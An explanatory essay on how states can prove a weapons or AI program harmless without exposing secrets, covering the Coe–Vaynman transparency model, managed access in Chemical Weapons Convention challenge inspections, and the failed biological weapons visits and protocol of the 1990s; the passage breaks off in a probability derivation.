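# Managed access and neutral certifiers: proving a weapons or AI program harmless without revealing its secrets

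## What limited transparency is and why a threatened state might choose it

Under limited transparency, a state lets outsiders check one agreed fact about a sensitive program while keeping the rest hidden. The fact might be that a chemical plant makes no nerve agent, or that a data center has trained no AI model above an agreed size. Two international bodies routinely do this kind of work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the treaty that bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors to check that members obey it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, inspection and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

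The inspected state, or host, is the state whose site or program inspectors examine. Under managed access, the host may cover, restrict or remove sensitive things, but it must still let the inspectors answer the question they came to settle. The chemical treaty, for example, lets the host shroud equipment. A neutral certifier is a third party that examines a program and tells others its conclusion without passing on the details.

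Suppose a government has an AI program on its soil that a rival fears. The government thinks the rival may attack the program before it matures, and wants to show that the program is no threat. But the rival could use whatever it learns against the government. It could copy a training method and overtake the government. It could learn enough about the computer security to steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and so obtain the model itself. Or it could record where the buildings are and bomb them later.

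### The fear of a preventive attack

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability later. The worry that a technological lead might provoke one is much older than AI. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, quotes a 1960 passage by the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought that a nation close to an unbeatable surprise-attack weapon might have reason to renounce it, "if there is any possible way to do so," since an enemy could otherwise strike in desperation while it still had the chance.

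In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on the same worry. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The theory starts from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project through covert action or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centers. If every power expects this, none makes a bid for dominance. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which would follow an attack, the sabotage would come before the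 rival's project succeeded.

The likelihood of such an attack is very uncertain. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that writers on the subject differ dramatically in their estimates, with Hendrycks and his co-authors near the top of the range. Patell and Guest also doubt that AI could give any country a decisive and lasting advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent. They still take the danger seriously because governments act on what they perceive, so a program can draw an attack by looking dangerous.

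MAIM's most serious difficulty is that a state must be able to recognize threatening projects if it means to sabotage only those. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that it often could not. Chips, computing power and data centers are visible from outside but are unreliable measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model far more cheaply than comparable American models, and senior US policymakers said they were surprised when it was released in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence reports to keep up with. A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough, or it could see a rival stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Closer spying would help, but a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn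 how it got there, so the rival has a strong reason to keep spies out. Better defenses are also dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects become very resistant to hacking and sabotage, the only deterrent left is the threat of missiles.

A state whose program really is harmless has most to fear from a rival's mistaken alarm, so a credible outside check would be very useful to it. The check could help even if it left some doubt. Patell and Guest observe that a rival unsure whether decisive AI is possible, or whether the other side is close to it, may need only a modest increase in confidence to stay below the point at which it would attack. They are writing about a slightly different case, a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to destroy its adversaries. The main weakness of such a promise is that governments and their intentions change. A certifier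 who counts chips or examines training records does not have to judge intentions. But the certifier's findings also become outdated, because a program that is harmless in March may not be in September, so the rival will want further inspections.

### Why opening the doors is dangerous

A harmless state could show that it is harmless by letting its rival inspect it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom do this because the access needed to reveal cheating also reveals other things, which the monitoring state could use in a war or an arms race. They use this to explain why states arm against each other when they could often reach the same balance by agreement and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find that incomplete, since a state can always reveal its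 compliance by giving the other side enough access to its territory.

They work this out in a formal model. State A monitors. State B may try to arm in secret, at a cost $k$, and each attempt succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If an attempt fails, A detects it with probability $\tau$, which rises with the quality of the monitoring. B will refrain from secret cheating only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V).$$

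The left side is what B stands to lose. $S$ is how much more the two sides get in total from the deal than they would after it collapsed, and it limits the reward that A can offer B for complying. The bracket is the chance that the cheating is revealed, either because it works and everyone can see B's new arms, or because it fails and A catches B. The discount factor $\delta$ makes later gains and losses count for less than present ones. The right side is what B hopes to gain. $W$ is the value to B of a conflict once B has armed, and $V$ is what B gets if A catches and punishes it.

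Coe and Vaynman call the lowest level of monitoring that keeps B honest, for a given temptation, the transparency requirement, $\tau_{\min}$. It is higher when B could arm quickly or when the new weapon would matter a lot. If A's own spies and satellites already meet it, the two sides need no inspections.

If they do need inspections, a security requirement comes in as well. Inspectors learn where things are, who runs them and what is in short supply, so that A's prospects in a conflict improve as B opens up. At some level of openness, $\tau_{\max}$, A begins to do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this and will not open up that far. A deal with inspections is possible only if

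$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau_{\max},$$

and when each gain in transparency costs B a great deal of security, no level of openness satisfies both conditions. A then cannot tell a compliant B from a cheating one, even though B may have nothing to hide except its weaknesses.

In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing else of military use, a deal would always be available, however strong B's temptation to cheat. The two sides could increase monitoring until A was almost certain to detect cheating immediately. A would then be no worse placed to respond than it would have been without a deal, and both sides would have saved the cost of arming in the meantime. So on this theory, the obstacle to a deal is that monitoring leaks other secrets.

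Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count in the dockyards, but reached no agreement on armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. British officials opposed such inspections partly because they would have exposed how low the country's stocks were. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory meant to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. These records are good evidence that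 officials worried about the trade-off and bargained over it, but weaker evidence that the failed talks would have succeeded without it, since the states had other quarrels at the time.

The trade-off is more severe when a check has to be more intrusive and when other secrets sit beside the thing being checked. AI is a hard case on both counts. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of training compute. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A large cluster of chips is easy to detect because it draws power and needs cooling, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask for chip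 inventories, network traffic and details of the work itself. This information could reveal how fast the country can mobilize computing power and which sites support its security services. Harack and colleagues single out the risk of revealing where chips are located. Inspectors who confirm that every chip is at its declared address also obtain a list of those addresses, which an army that relies on the chips will not want a rival to have.

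*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a technology for collecting or processing more information about compliance may also make espionage more effective, and that a state that expects this will ask for less monitoring.

### Separating who sees from who is told

When a rival sends its own inspectors, it learns whatever they see. In their conclusion, Coe and Vaynman raise the possibility of a third-party monitor that receives the access it needs and in exchange reveals only whether the state is complying. In principle, they write, this "averts the trade-off altogether." In their model's terms, the chance of detection rises while the rival's prospects in a war do not change.

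In practice the parties have three things to settle: what the inspector may see, what the inspector may report, and to whom.

Managed access limits what the inspector sees. This protects the host even from a dishonest inspector, who cannot reveal what they never saw, but each restriction also removes evidence. Limits on reporting let the inspector see the evidence and rely on their discretion. The narrowest report is a yes/no attestation, which states whether a defined condition is met and gives no supporting data. The fullest is a set of detailed findings, with the measurements, places and reasoning behind a conclusion. An inspector may walk through every room of a data center and still issue a single sentence, but its readers cannot check the work and must trust the inspector.

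The danger of disclosing a document depends on who receives it. A floor plan filed with an international secretariat has little military use until someone passes it to an air force. But a threatened state that wants to avert an attack cannot restrict disclosure as tightly as it likes, because the government that might order the attack has to learn at least the conclusion drawn from the information.

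Hosts may also want proof that monitors stayed within the limits. Daley proposes a standard he calls filterability, under which the host can verify what a monitor collected, kept and disclosed. He concedes that nobody has yet shown this to be workable for AI computing against a determined state.

### False assurance and leakage

Coe and Vaynman give two reasons why a state might distrust a third-party monitor. The monitor may be biased and not report cheating it has found. This creates false assurance, a favorable conclusion about a state that is breaking the rule. Or the adversary may penetrate the monitor and obtain information the monitor was supposed to withhold, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. This is leakage, the passage of protected information to someone who should not have it.

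Even an honest inspector gives false assurance if the violation was under a cover or in an undeclared building. Iraq used undeclared buildings to hide a nuclear weapons program from the IAEA before 1991. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification for AI into two tasks, checking that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what their owners claim and checking that no undeclared uses exist. The second is much harder because a state can demonstrate a capability by using it but has no comparable way to demonstrate that it lacks one. Harack and colleagues think the finite number of chips helps somewhat. The more of a country's known stock inspectors can account for, the less remains for a hidden project, although secretly made chips would not be counted.

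Information can leak without a spy. Daley points out that a series of bare attestations may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, particularly to an analyst who combines them with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records. A rival can also store today's answers and study them with better tools in ten years. A single yes or no reveals very little, but weekly answers reveal more, so a regime's designers would have to decide how often they need to ask.

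False assurance hurts the rival, who relaxes despite a real threat, while leakage hurts the host. Each side will therefore press for the rules that protect it. Daley expects this pressure to escalate because a host that fears spying releases less data, the remaining doubt leads critics in the other country to demand more access, and that demand confirms the host's fear.

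## Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW runs, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its members declare their relevant chemical plants to the OPCW, which inspects them routinely. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty may also demand a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW sends a team to a site on the other member's territory, declared or not. The negotiators worked out managed access mainly because such a demand could bring foreigners into any military base or weapons laboratory.

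### The retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

In April 1984, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. It would have given inspectors access to suspect government sites at very short notice with no right of refusal, an approach that became known as "anytime, anywhere." The Soviet Union objected that this would allow espionage. But in 1987 it accepted mandatory inspections, and American and British officials then had to consider carefully what foreign inspectors might see at their own most secret sites.

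From the late 1980s, the British government ran practice inspections at its own facilities, including military ones, to find ways of answering inspectors' questions without giving away national secrets. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records the lessons that John Walker, an arms control official at the British Foreign Office, drew from these exercises. Walker concluded that the owners of even the most sensitive building can provide some form of access if they prepare the site carefully and set limits. He also advised hosts to admit when they did not know an answer and then find it, because a wrong answer was worse than a late one. When a site's staff seemed very eager to help, inspectors began to suspect that someone was leading them away from something.

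By 1991, the United States had given up its demand for unlimited access, much as it had earlier over missile inspections. The convention's final text keeps the right to inspect anywhere but requires inspectors to negotiate with the host over how much they see. Diplomats later wrote managed access into a failed protocol on biological weapons and into the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trial inspections by 2002, according to Tucker. All of these trials used teams of roughly ten people, so they provide little evidence of how an inspection would work at a large military or industrial complex, where the OPCW might need several times as many inspectors.

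### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Article IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* creates the right to a challenge inspection. Part X of the Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the detailed timetable.

The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to its Executive Council of 41 member states. The request must specify the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the treaty provisions the accuser thinks the other state may be breaking, and the information behind the concern. The Director-General has one hour to acknowledge the request. The accuser may supply the exact location later, but must do so in time for the host to learn it at least 12 hours before the inspection team arrives.

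The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Stopping the inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Because the threshold counts all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting to let the inspection go ahead.

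The Director-General picks the team, which may not include nationals of either state. The table gives the latest permitted times for the slowest case, an undeclared site where the host disputes the boundary of the inspection area.

| Hours after the team lands | What the treaty requires by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
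| 24 | The host proposes its own boundary, and talks at the point of entry end |
| 36 | The host brings the team to the boundary |
| 108 | The host gives access inside the boundary that the accuser requested |
| 192 | The inspection ends, 84 hours after access, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The host may draw a different boundary, but it must enclose the whole of the requested area. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's boundary becomes final. The host must still give the inspectors access within the area they originally requested, which limits what the inspectors lose. Arguing gains the host time. With the minimum notice, it can keep inspectors out of the buildings for 120 hours (five days) after learning which site they want to see.

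During those days, once the inspectors reach the boundary, they can watch the exits, photograph traffic, search departing vehicles under managed access, and take air, soil, wipe and waste-water samples from a strip up to 50 meters wide outside it. This makes it hard for a host to truck out a production line unseen. But the treaty exempts people on foot and private passenger cars leaving the site from inspection, so a scientist could drive home with a notebook or a small flask. The host itself may also have kept the record of vehicles that left before the team arrived at the site.

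Inspectors get access faster at declared sites. The host must bring them to the boundary within 24 hours of their landing, and at declared industrial plants the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan before access may last at most three hours.

The accusing state may also send an observer, who can be its own national or a citizen of a third member state. The observer sees whatever the host allows, may make recommendations to the inspectors, and may contact the accusing state's embassy throughout the inspection. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings. This greatly weakens the separation, described in the previous section, between the person who sees the site and the government that is told the findings. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal, which is likely to look bad for the host.

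After returning, the team has 72 hours to write a preliminary report, which the Director-General passes to both states and the Council. The host receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end. It may point out confidential information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, and the OPCW's staff, at their discretion, remove it where they can. The final report is due within 30 days and goes to every member of the treaty. It describes in general terms what the team did and found, and assesses how much access the host gave and whether that was enough for the inspection. The details stay in an appendix at the OPCW's headquarters.

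The inspectors leave the verdict to the Council, which is made up of governments. It reviews their report and considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The report falls between a yes/no attestation and detailed findings.

### What the host may hide and what it owes

Part X lists measures a host may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, shroud equipment and displays, log off computers and turn off devices that show data. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. The host can also propose measures that are not on the list.

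Random selective access allows the host to open only some of the buildings, or some of the rooms in a sensitive building, provided that the inspectors choose which. Suppose that a laboratory has $N$ rooms, that $m$ of them contain illegal work, and that the inspectors pick $k$ with no clue where to look. The chance that they enter at least one of the illegal rooms is

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

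If two of 40 rooms are illegal and inspectors visit ten at random, they have about a 44 percent chance of finding at least one illegal room. With 20 visits, the chance rises to 76 percent. These figures assume that the host cannot clean up a room after the inspectors choose it, so they have to choose each room shortly before entering. Inspectors can do better than chance if they have noticed a clue, such as an odd ventilation duct.

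The host may also restrict chemical analysis to testing whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called schedules, or the substances they break down into. Inspectors commonly use a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its components, and a mass spectrometer, which breaks each component into charged fragments. The masses of the fragments form a pattern that identifies the chemical. A full analysis could reveal the recipe of a new explosive or a valuable industrial catalyst. Under the restriction, inspectors compare the patterns only with those of listed chemicals, so everything else in the sample remains unidentified.

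This is the closest the chemical treaty comes to a pure yes/no answer, but the test covers only the chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules, while the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. Novichok nerve agents were added to the schedules only in June 2020, two years after one of them killed a woman in England. Until then, the test could have found nothing in a laboratory full of Novichok. Epibatidine is still unlisted. Russia "highly likely" used this toxin to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

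In return for these protections, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access" consistent with its constitutional duties on property and searches. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access to anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors, in turn, must start with the least intrusive methods and collect only what bears on the accusation, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

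The treaty does not specify what counts as "every reasonable effort." Inspectors who remain unconvinced cannot force their way in, but they can report that the host's restrictions kept them from answering the question. The Council and the other members can then draw their own conclusions.

### An example: a laboratory with a lawful secret

A naval laboratory might be developing a secret but lawful coating that makes ships harder to detect by radar. A rival learns that the laboratory has strong ventilation and buys organophosphorus compounds, the chemical family that includes nerve agents. The rival then requests a challenge inspection.

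Before the inspectors enter, the host tells them which areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons, but it does not have to explain the coating. Staff clear the formulas from the desks, log off the computers and cover the instruments in the radar test chamber. The inspectors then look for things that a nerve agent program would need and a coating program would not, such as equipment for filling munitions. They take wipe samples from the work surfaces and test them only for scheduled chemicals. At the test chamber, the host lifts enough of the cover to show there are no chemical vessels or pipes underneath.

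The host still needs to explain the organophosphorus compounds. It can use what Walker called audit trails, records that let an inspector follow an activity from one document to another. Purchase orders, stock records and waste receipts can show how much the laboratory bought, used and threw away, with the coating's composition blacked out. If the quantities add up, no large amount has gone to a hidden use.

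Now suppose the coating contains dimethyl methylphosphonate, a flame retardant that is on the schedules because it can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin. The test would come back "present" whether the use was innocent or not, so the restriction on analysis would begin to hurt the host. The host would have to decide how much of the formula to reveal to clear itself. It might show one inspector the relevant part of a batch record and keep the document on the premises. A host with a real weapons program could offer the same explanation, so the inspectors would want the quantities and the equipment to support it.

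Even if everything goes well, the rival's observer will learn the layout of the parts of the laboratory that the host opened and which areas the host was most anxious to cover.

### Keeping the inspectors' knowledge secret

The treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs how the OPCW handles the information it receives. The OPCW may ask for only the minimum it needs. Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that its release could damage that state or the working of the treaty. The Annex required the OPCW to set up a classification system, which now has three levels called Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. Staff see confidential material only if their work requires it, and as far as possible they store it in a form that does not identify the plant it came from. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one facility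 can stay locked up there, so that they never enter the OPCW's files in The Hague.

Inspectors may not pass on confidential information even after they leave the OPCW. They also sign individual secrecy agreements, which last for their employment and five years afterward. The host learns in advance which inspectors the OPCW proposes to designate. These rules matter more because the OPCW limits most inspectors to seven years of service, so people who know the insides of other countries' plants regularly leave for new employers. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes the loss of expertise under this policy as a problem. Since 2024 the OPCW has been able to rehire some former inspectors.

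If a member alleges a leak, the Director-General must promptly investigate. The Director-General can discipline a guilty staff member and, in serious cases, waive the person's immunity so that a national court can try them. When a dispute over a breach involves both a state and the OPCW, it goes to a Confidentiality Commission appointed by the conference of all members. The OPCW itself is not liable for its staff's breaches, so a host whose secrets escape may see someone punished but cannot claim damages from the OPCW for that person's breach. This is a serious gap for commercial secrets but matters less for military ones, since money would do little to repair the harm.

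### The American exemptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which put the treaty into effect in the United States, gives the American government more protection than managed access does. The President may refuse an inspection of any facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The law also forbids the OPCW from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad.

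Arms control specialists, including Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, criticized these provisions and warned that other countries would copy them. The criticism is legally strong. Article IX provides that each member "shall permit" a challenge inspection. The treaty's national security clause lets a host limit access during an inspection if it offers other evidence, but does not let it turn the team away. Less obviously, the ban on exporting samples would make test results less credible. The OPCW can analyze samples on the spot with portable equipment or send them to approved laboratories in different countries. Under the ban, any off-site analysis would have to take place in the United States, and a rival that already suspects Washington would have little faith in the result.

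The argument for letting a President refuse an inspection is that he or she needs a last resort for the rare site where even managed access would do grave harm. But Walker's experience suggests there may be no such site. The power to refuse also weakens other governments' confidence before anyone uses it, since they know a refusal would be legal under American law.

### Why nobody has used it

The OPCW reported that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection as of July 2025, and no request appears to have followed by late October 2026. Members have nonetheless accused one another of violations. By 2002, the United States was accusing Iran, and Cuba was accusing the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. In 2018, the American ambassador to the OPCW told other members that Iran had failed to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs (The Algemeiner, *US Ambassador*, 2018). Stricker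 (2026), in *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, a memo from a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, writes that the United States, Israel and several allies still think Iran has an illicit program. After a gas attack in 2018 killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma, Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered a request against Syria and called it "uncharted territory."

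States have used milder procedures. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom asked the Council to obtain a clarification from Russia. Russia replied in eight days, within the treaty's ten-day limit, and France sent a follow-up letter in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The request was probably about Navalny. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* says the same five countries had concluded in February that epibatidine killed him.

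The disuse may mean that the threat of inspection deters cheating, though the accusers evidently do not think it has deterred everyone. Another explanation is that the OPCW is not ready. In 2025, 51 members had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had sent no information on radio frequencies. In an exercise at Tucker's workshop, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors to an invented country, but the two airlines flying there could seat only ten people per flight. Money is also short. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the Director-General warned in October 2026 that late payments by members, particularly the United States, might force the OPCW to cut core activities. These problems could delay or weaken an inspection, but they do not explain why nobody asked for one in the preceding decades.

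Tucker gives several reasons why an accuser might not request a challenge inspection. The request has to include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose a spy or a tapped telephone line. The accused may retaliate with a request of its own. Even a competent team is unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of oddities that the accused can dispute. An accuser that had publicly claimed to be certain would then be worse off than before, and the accused could present the result as an acquittal. Some governments also describe a challenge as an abuse of power, so requesting one harms the accuser diplomatically.

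Alternatives to a challenge inspection often suit the case better. The OPCW has carried out special missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. A country where someone has used a poison can invite inspectors to confirm what it was, without the suspected culprit's permission. Their findings cannot show where the poison came from, but a challenge inspection could do so only if the accuser knew which building to name.

 

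The risks to the accuser seem to explain the American record on Iran best. The United States openly accused Iran for more than twenty years, so diplomatic embarrassment alone can hardly have held it back. But governments rarely publish their reasons for not acting, and the evidence for any of these explanations is indirect.

### What routine inspections show

Managed access in a challenge inspection has therefore been tested only in rehearsals, in which the host wanted the exercise to work. Real experience comes from routine inspections of industry. In the years just before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 of these a year, most at ordinary plants that produce organic chemicals in bulk and have no connection with weapons. According to Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the convention's monitoring reaches further into private business than that of any earlier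 treaty and covers over 95 percent of the relevant chemical industry.

For some plants, the OPCW and the host agree in advance which areas inspectors may enter, how they will take samples and which records they may read. Companies with valuable trade secrets have been inspected under such agreements for decades. This is good evidence that repeated international inspection can be compatible with commercial secrecy, at least when the rules are familiar and nobody has accused the host of anything. It is much weaker evidence about a hostile host with something to hide, because routine inspectors visit sites the state has declared.

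Syria shows how much that matters. It joined the treaty in 2013, and by 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. But Koblentz writes that President Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons and had hidden munitions from the inspectors. These were discovered only after Assad fell from power in December 2024. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that in May 2026 an OPCW team, searching undeclared sites with the new government's support, found dozens of bombs and rockets.

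Even with a willing host, inspectors depended on the host's help. OPCW (2026) describes one military base that inspectors could not safely visit in 2025. Until they got there in January 2026, the OPCW had to ask the Syrian authorities to guard the undeclared items. The earlier statement that Syria's declared stockpile was gone had been true, but it was wrong to infer from it that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

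## Why managed access failed for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspectors. Governments have twice tried to fill that gap with inspections under managed access, and both attempts failed. In 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. From 1995 to 2001, about 55 states negotiated a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would have created an inspectorate resembling the OPCW.

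### The visits of 1991 to 1994

In late 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain. He revealed that Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, was developing biological weapons. Under American and British pressure, President Mikhail Gorbachev let experts from the two countries visit four Biopreparat institutes. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes these visits and those that followed. David Kelly was a British government microbiologist who took part in all of them, so he writes from one side. The governments were still keeping the official reports secret when he wrote.

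| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Biopreparat institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway (Utah), Fort Detrick (Maryland), Pine Bluff (Arkansas) and a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania |
| November 1992 | American and British, observing a Russian inquiry | Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, St. Petersburg (formerly Leningrad) |
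| Autumn 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk again |
| February 1994 | Russian | Pfizer sites at Vigo (Indiana) and Groton (Connecticut), and the Plum Island animal disease center (New York) |
| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

Before the 1991 visits, the two sides negotiated at length over team size, vaccinations and access, which gave the Soviet hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. Technical staff at Koltsovo admitted to smallpox research, but their superiors then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

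The September 1992 agreement was supposed to improve access. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the governments' communiqué promised "unlimited access" to non-military sites at any time, with samples, interviews and recordings. For military sites, the governments promised only to set up working groups to consider visits. Even at civilian sites, visitors had to respect proprietary information, and by May 1993 negotiators had turned that condition into rules that introduced managed access and limited sampling and recording.

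The first result was an inquiry by Russian academics into Pasechnik's old institute. The American and British observers asked the questions while the academics mostly watched. The academics then concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper, and the observers left deeply frustrated. The suspected state had chosen the panel, and the panel had not examined the institute seriously, which shows how a third party's verdict can be worthless to the other side.

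In 1993 and 1994, visitors gave about 24 hours' notice, but they could see only four sites. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other suspect organizations shared the grounds. The Russians defined a site by its legal owner and would open a neighboring facility only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. The teams still found signs of work since 1975 at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk that peaceful research did not explain, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons.

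### Pfizer and the end of the visits

Russia insisted on return visits. At Vigo, its team saw the ruins of an American anthrax plant from the Second World War. Pfizer, the drug company that owned the site, was so worried about its trade secrets there and at Groton that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. Kelly thought the visits probably did not harm Pfizer commercially. Evans Medical had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, but the Russians suspected it of making anthrax. With government advisers present, the company handled the Russian requests comfortably.

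The three governments never agreed on visits to military laboratories. "Rules of the Road" discussed in 1994 limited visits to two days and required both sides to agree on the purpose of each visit. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past weapons programs, but Russia's later account fell well short of what they expected. Senior officials gave their attention to other disputes with Moscow, which seemed easier to settle. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply, and the process ended.

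The Americans and British concluded that the Soviet Union had violated the convention from 1975 to 1991. They could not establish whether Russia had stopped, and Western analysts disagreed over whether its program was active, dormant or beyond revival. The Soviet team claimed after its 1991 tour that the United States kept a mothballed weapons capability. Russia denies having a stockpile or doing any illegal work, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

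The visitors met covers and locked doors, and they also entered none of the Soviet Defense Ministry's own biological weapons sites. A presentation from CISSM (2019), a research center at the University of Maryland, lists these sites, among them institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. Kelly regarded Biopreparat as the outer edge of the program, so even perfect access to its institutes would not have settled the main question.

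Where the teams did get in, they relied heavily on defectors. Pasechnik knew the first four institutes well. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who took part in the early visits on the Soviet side, later defected and confirmed that the hosts had deceived their visitors. Without such help, an inspector might have seen only a fermenter and heard a plausible story about vaccines. Kelly concluded that managed access needs a high level of cooperation, because visitors judge what is hidden by the explanations they get for it. Visitors who have heard an unlikely story about salt will not believe the same officials about quarantine.

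### The protocol's visits and investigations

By then, other governments were negotiating a protocol in the BWC Ad Hoc Group, a body open to all members of the convention. In September 1998, the American and Russian presidents issued a *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998) urging the group to finish its work. Tibor Tóth, the group's Hungarian chairman, presented a compromise draft in 2001.

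Under this draft, members would have declared certain facilities every year, including biodefense programs, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and sites working with listed germs and toxins. A new inspectorate would have chosen some of these at random for two-day "transparency visits" by up to four people, with about two weeks' notice. The host would have decided how much the visitors saw, and they could have taken samples only if the host offered. Members could also have invited visits, for example to get help with a declaration.

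Accusations would have led to investigations instead. Inspectors could have spent up to 84 hours at a suspect facility, or longer in the field investigating an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease. A facility investigation would have needed a majority vote of the organization's executive council, while a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty needs no such approval. The host could have used much the same covering measures as under the chemical treaty, and would have had the same duty to answer the inspectors' concern by other means.

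### The American case against it

On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. In his speech, printed in Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the protocol would miss cheats and expose honest members.

Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of facilities that could be relevant to the convention, and that the list kept changing. States would declare only some of these, and inspectors would visit only some of the declared ones. Suppose that a country has $N$ relevant facilities, declares $d$ of them and receives $v$ random visits a year to different sites. The chance that a facility picked blindly from the whole country gets a visit is

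$$\frac{d}{N}\cdot\frac{v}{d}=\frac{v}{N}.$$

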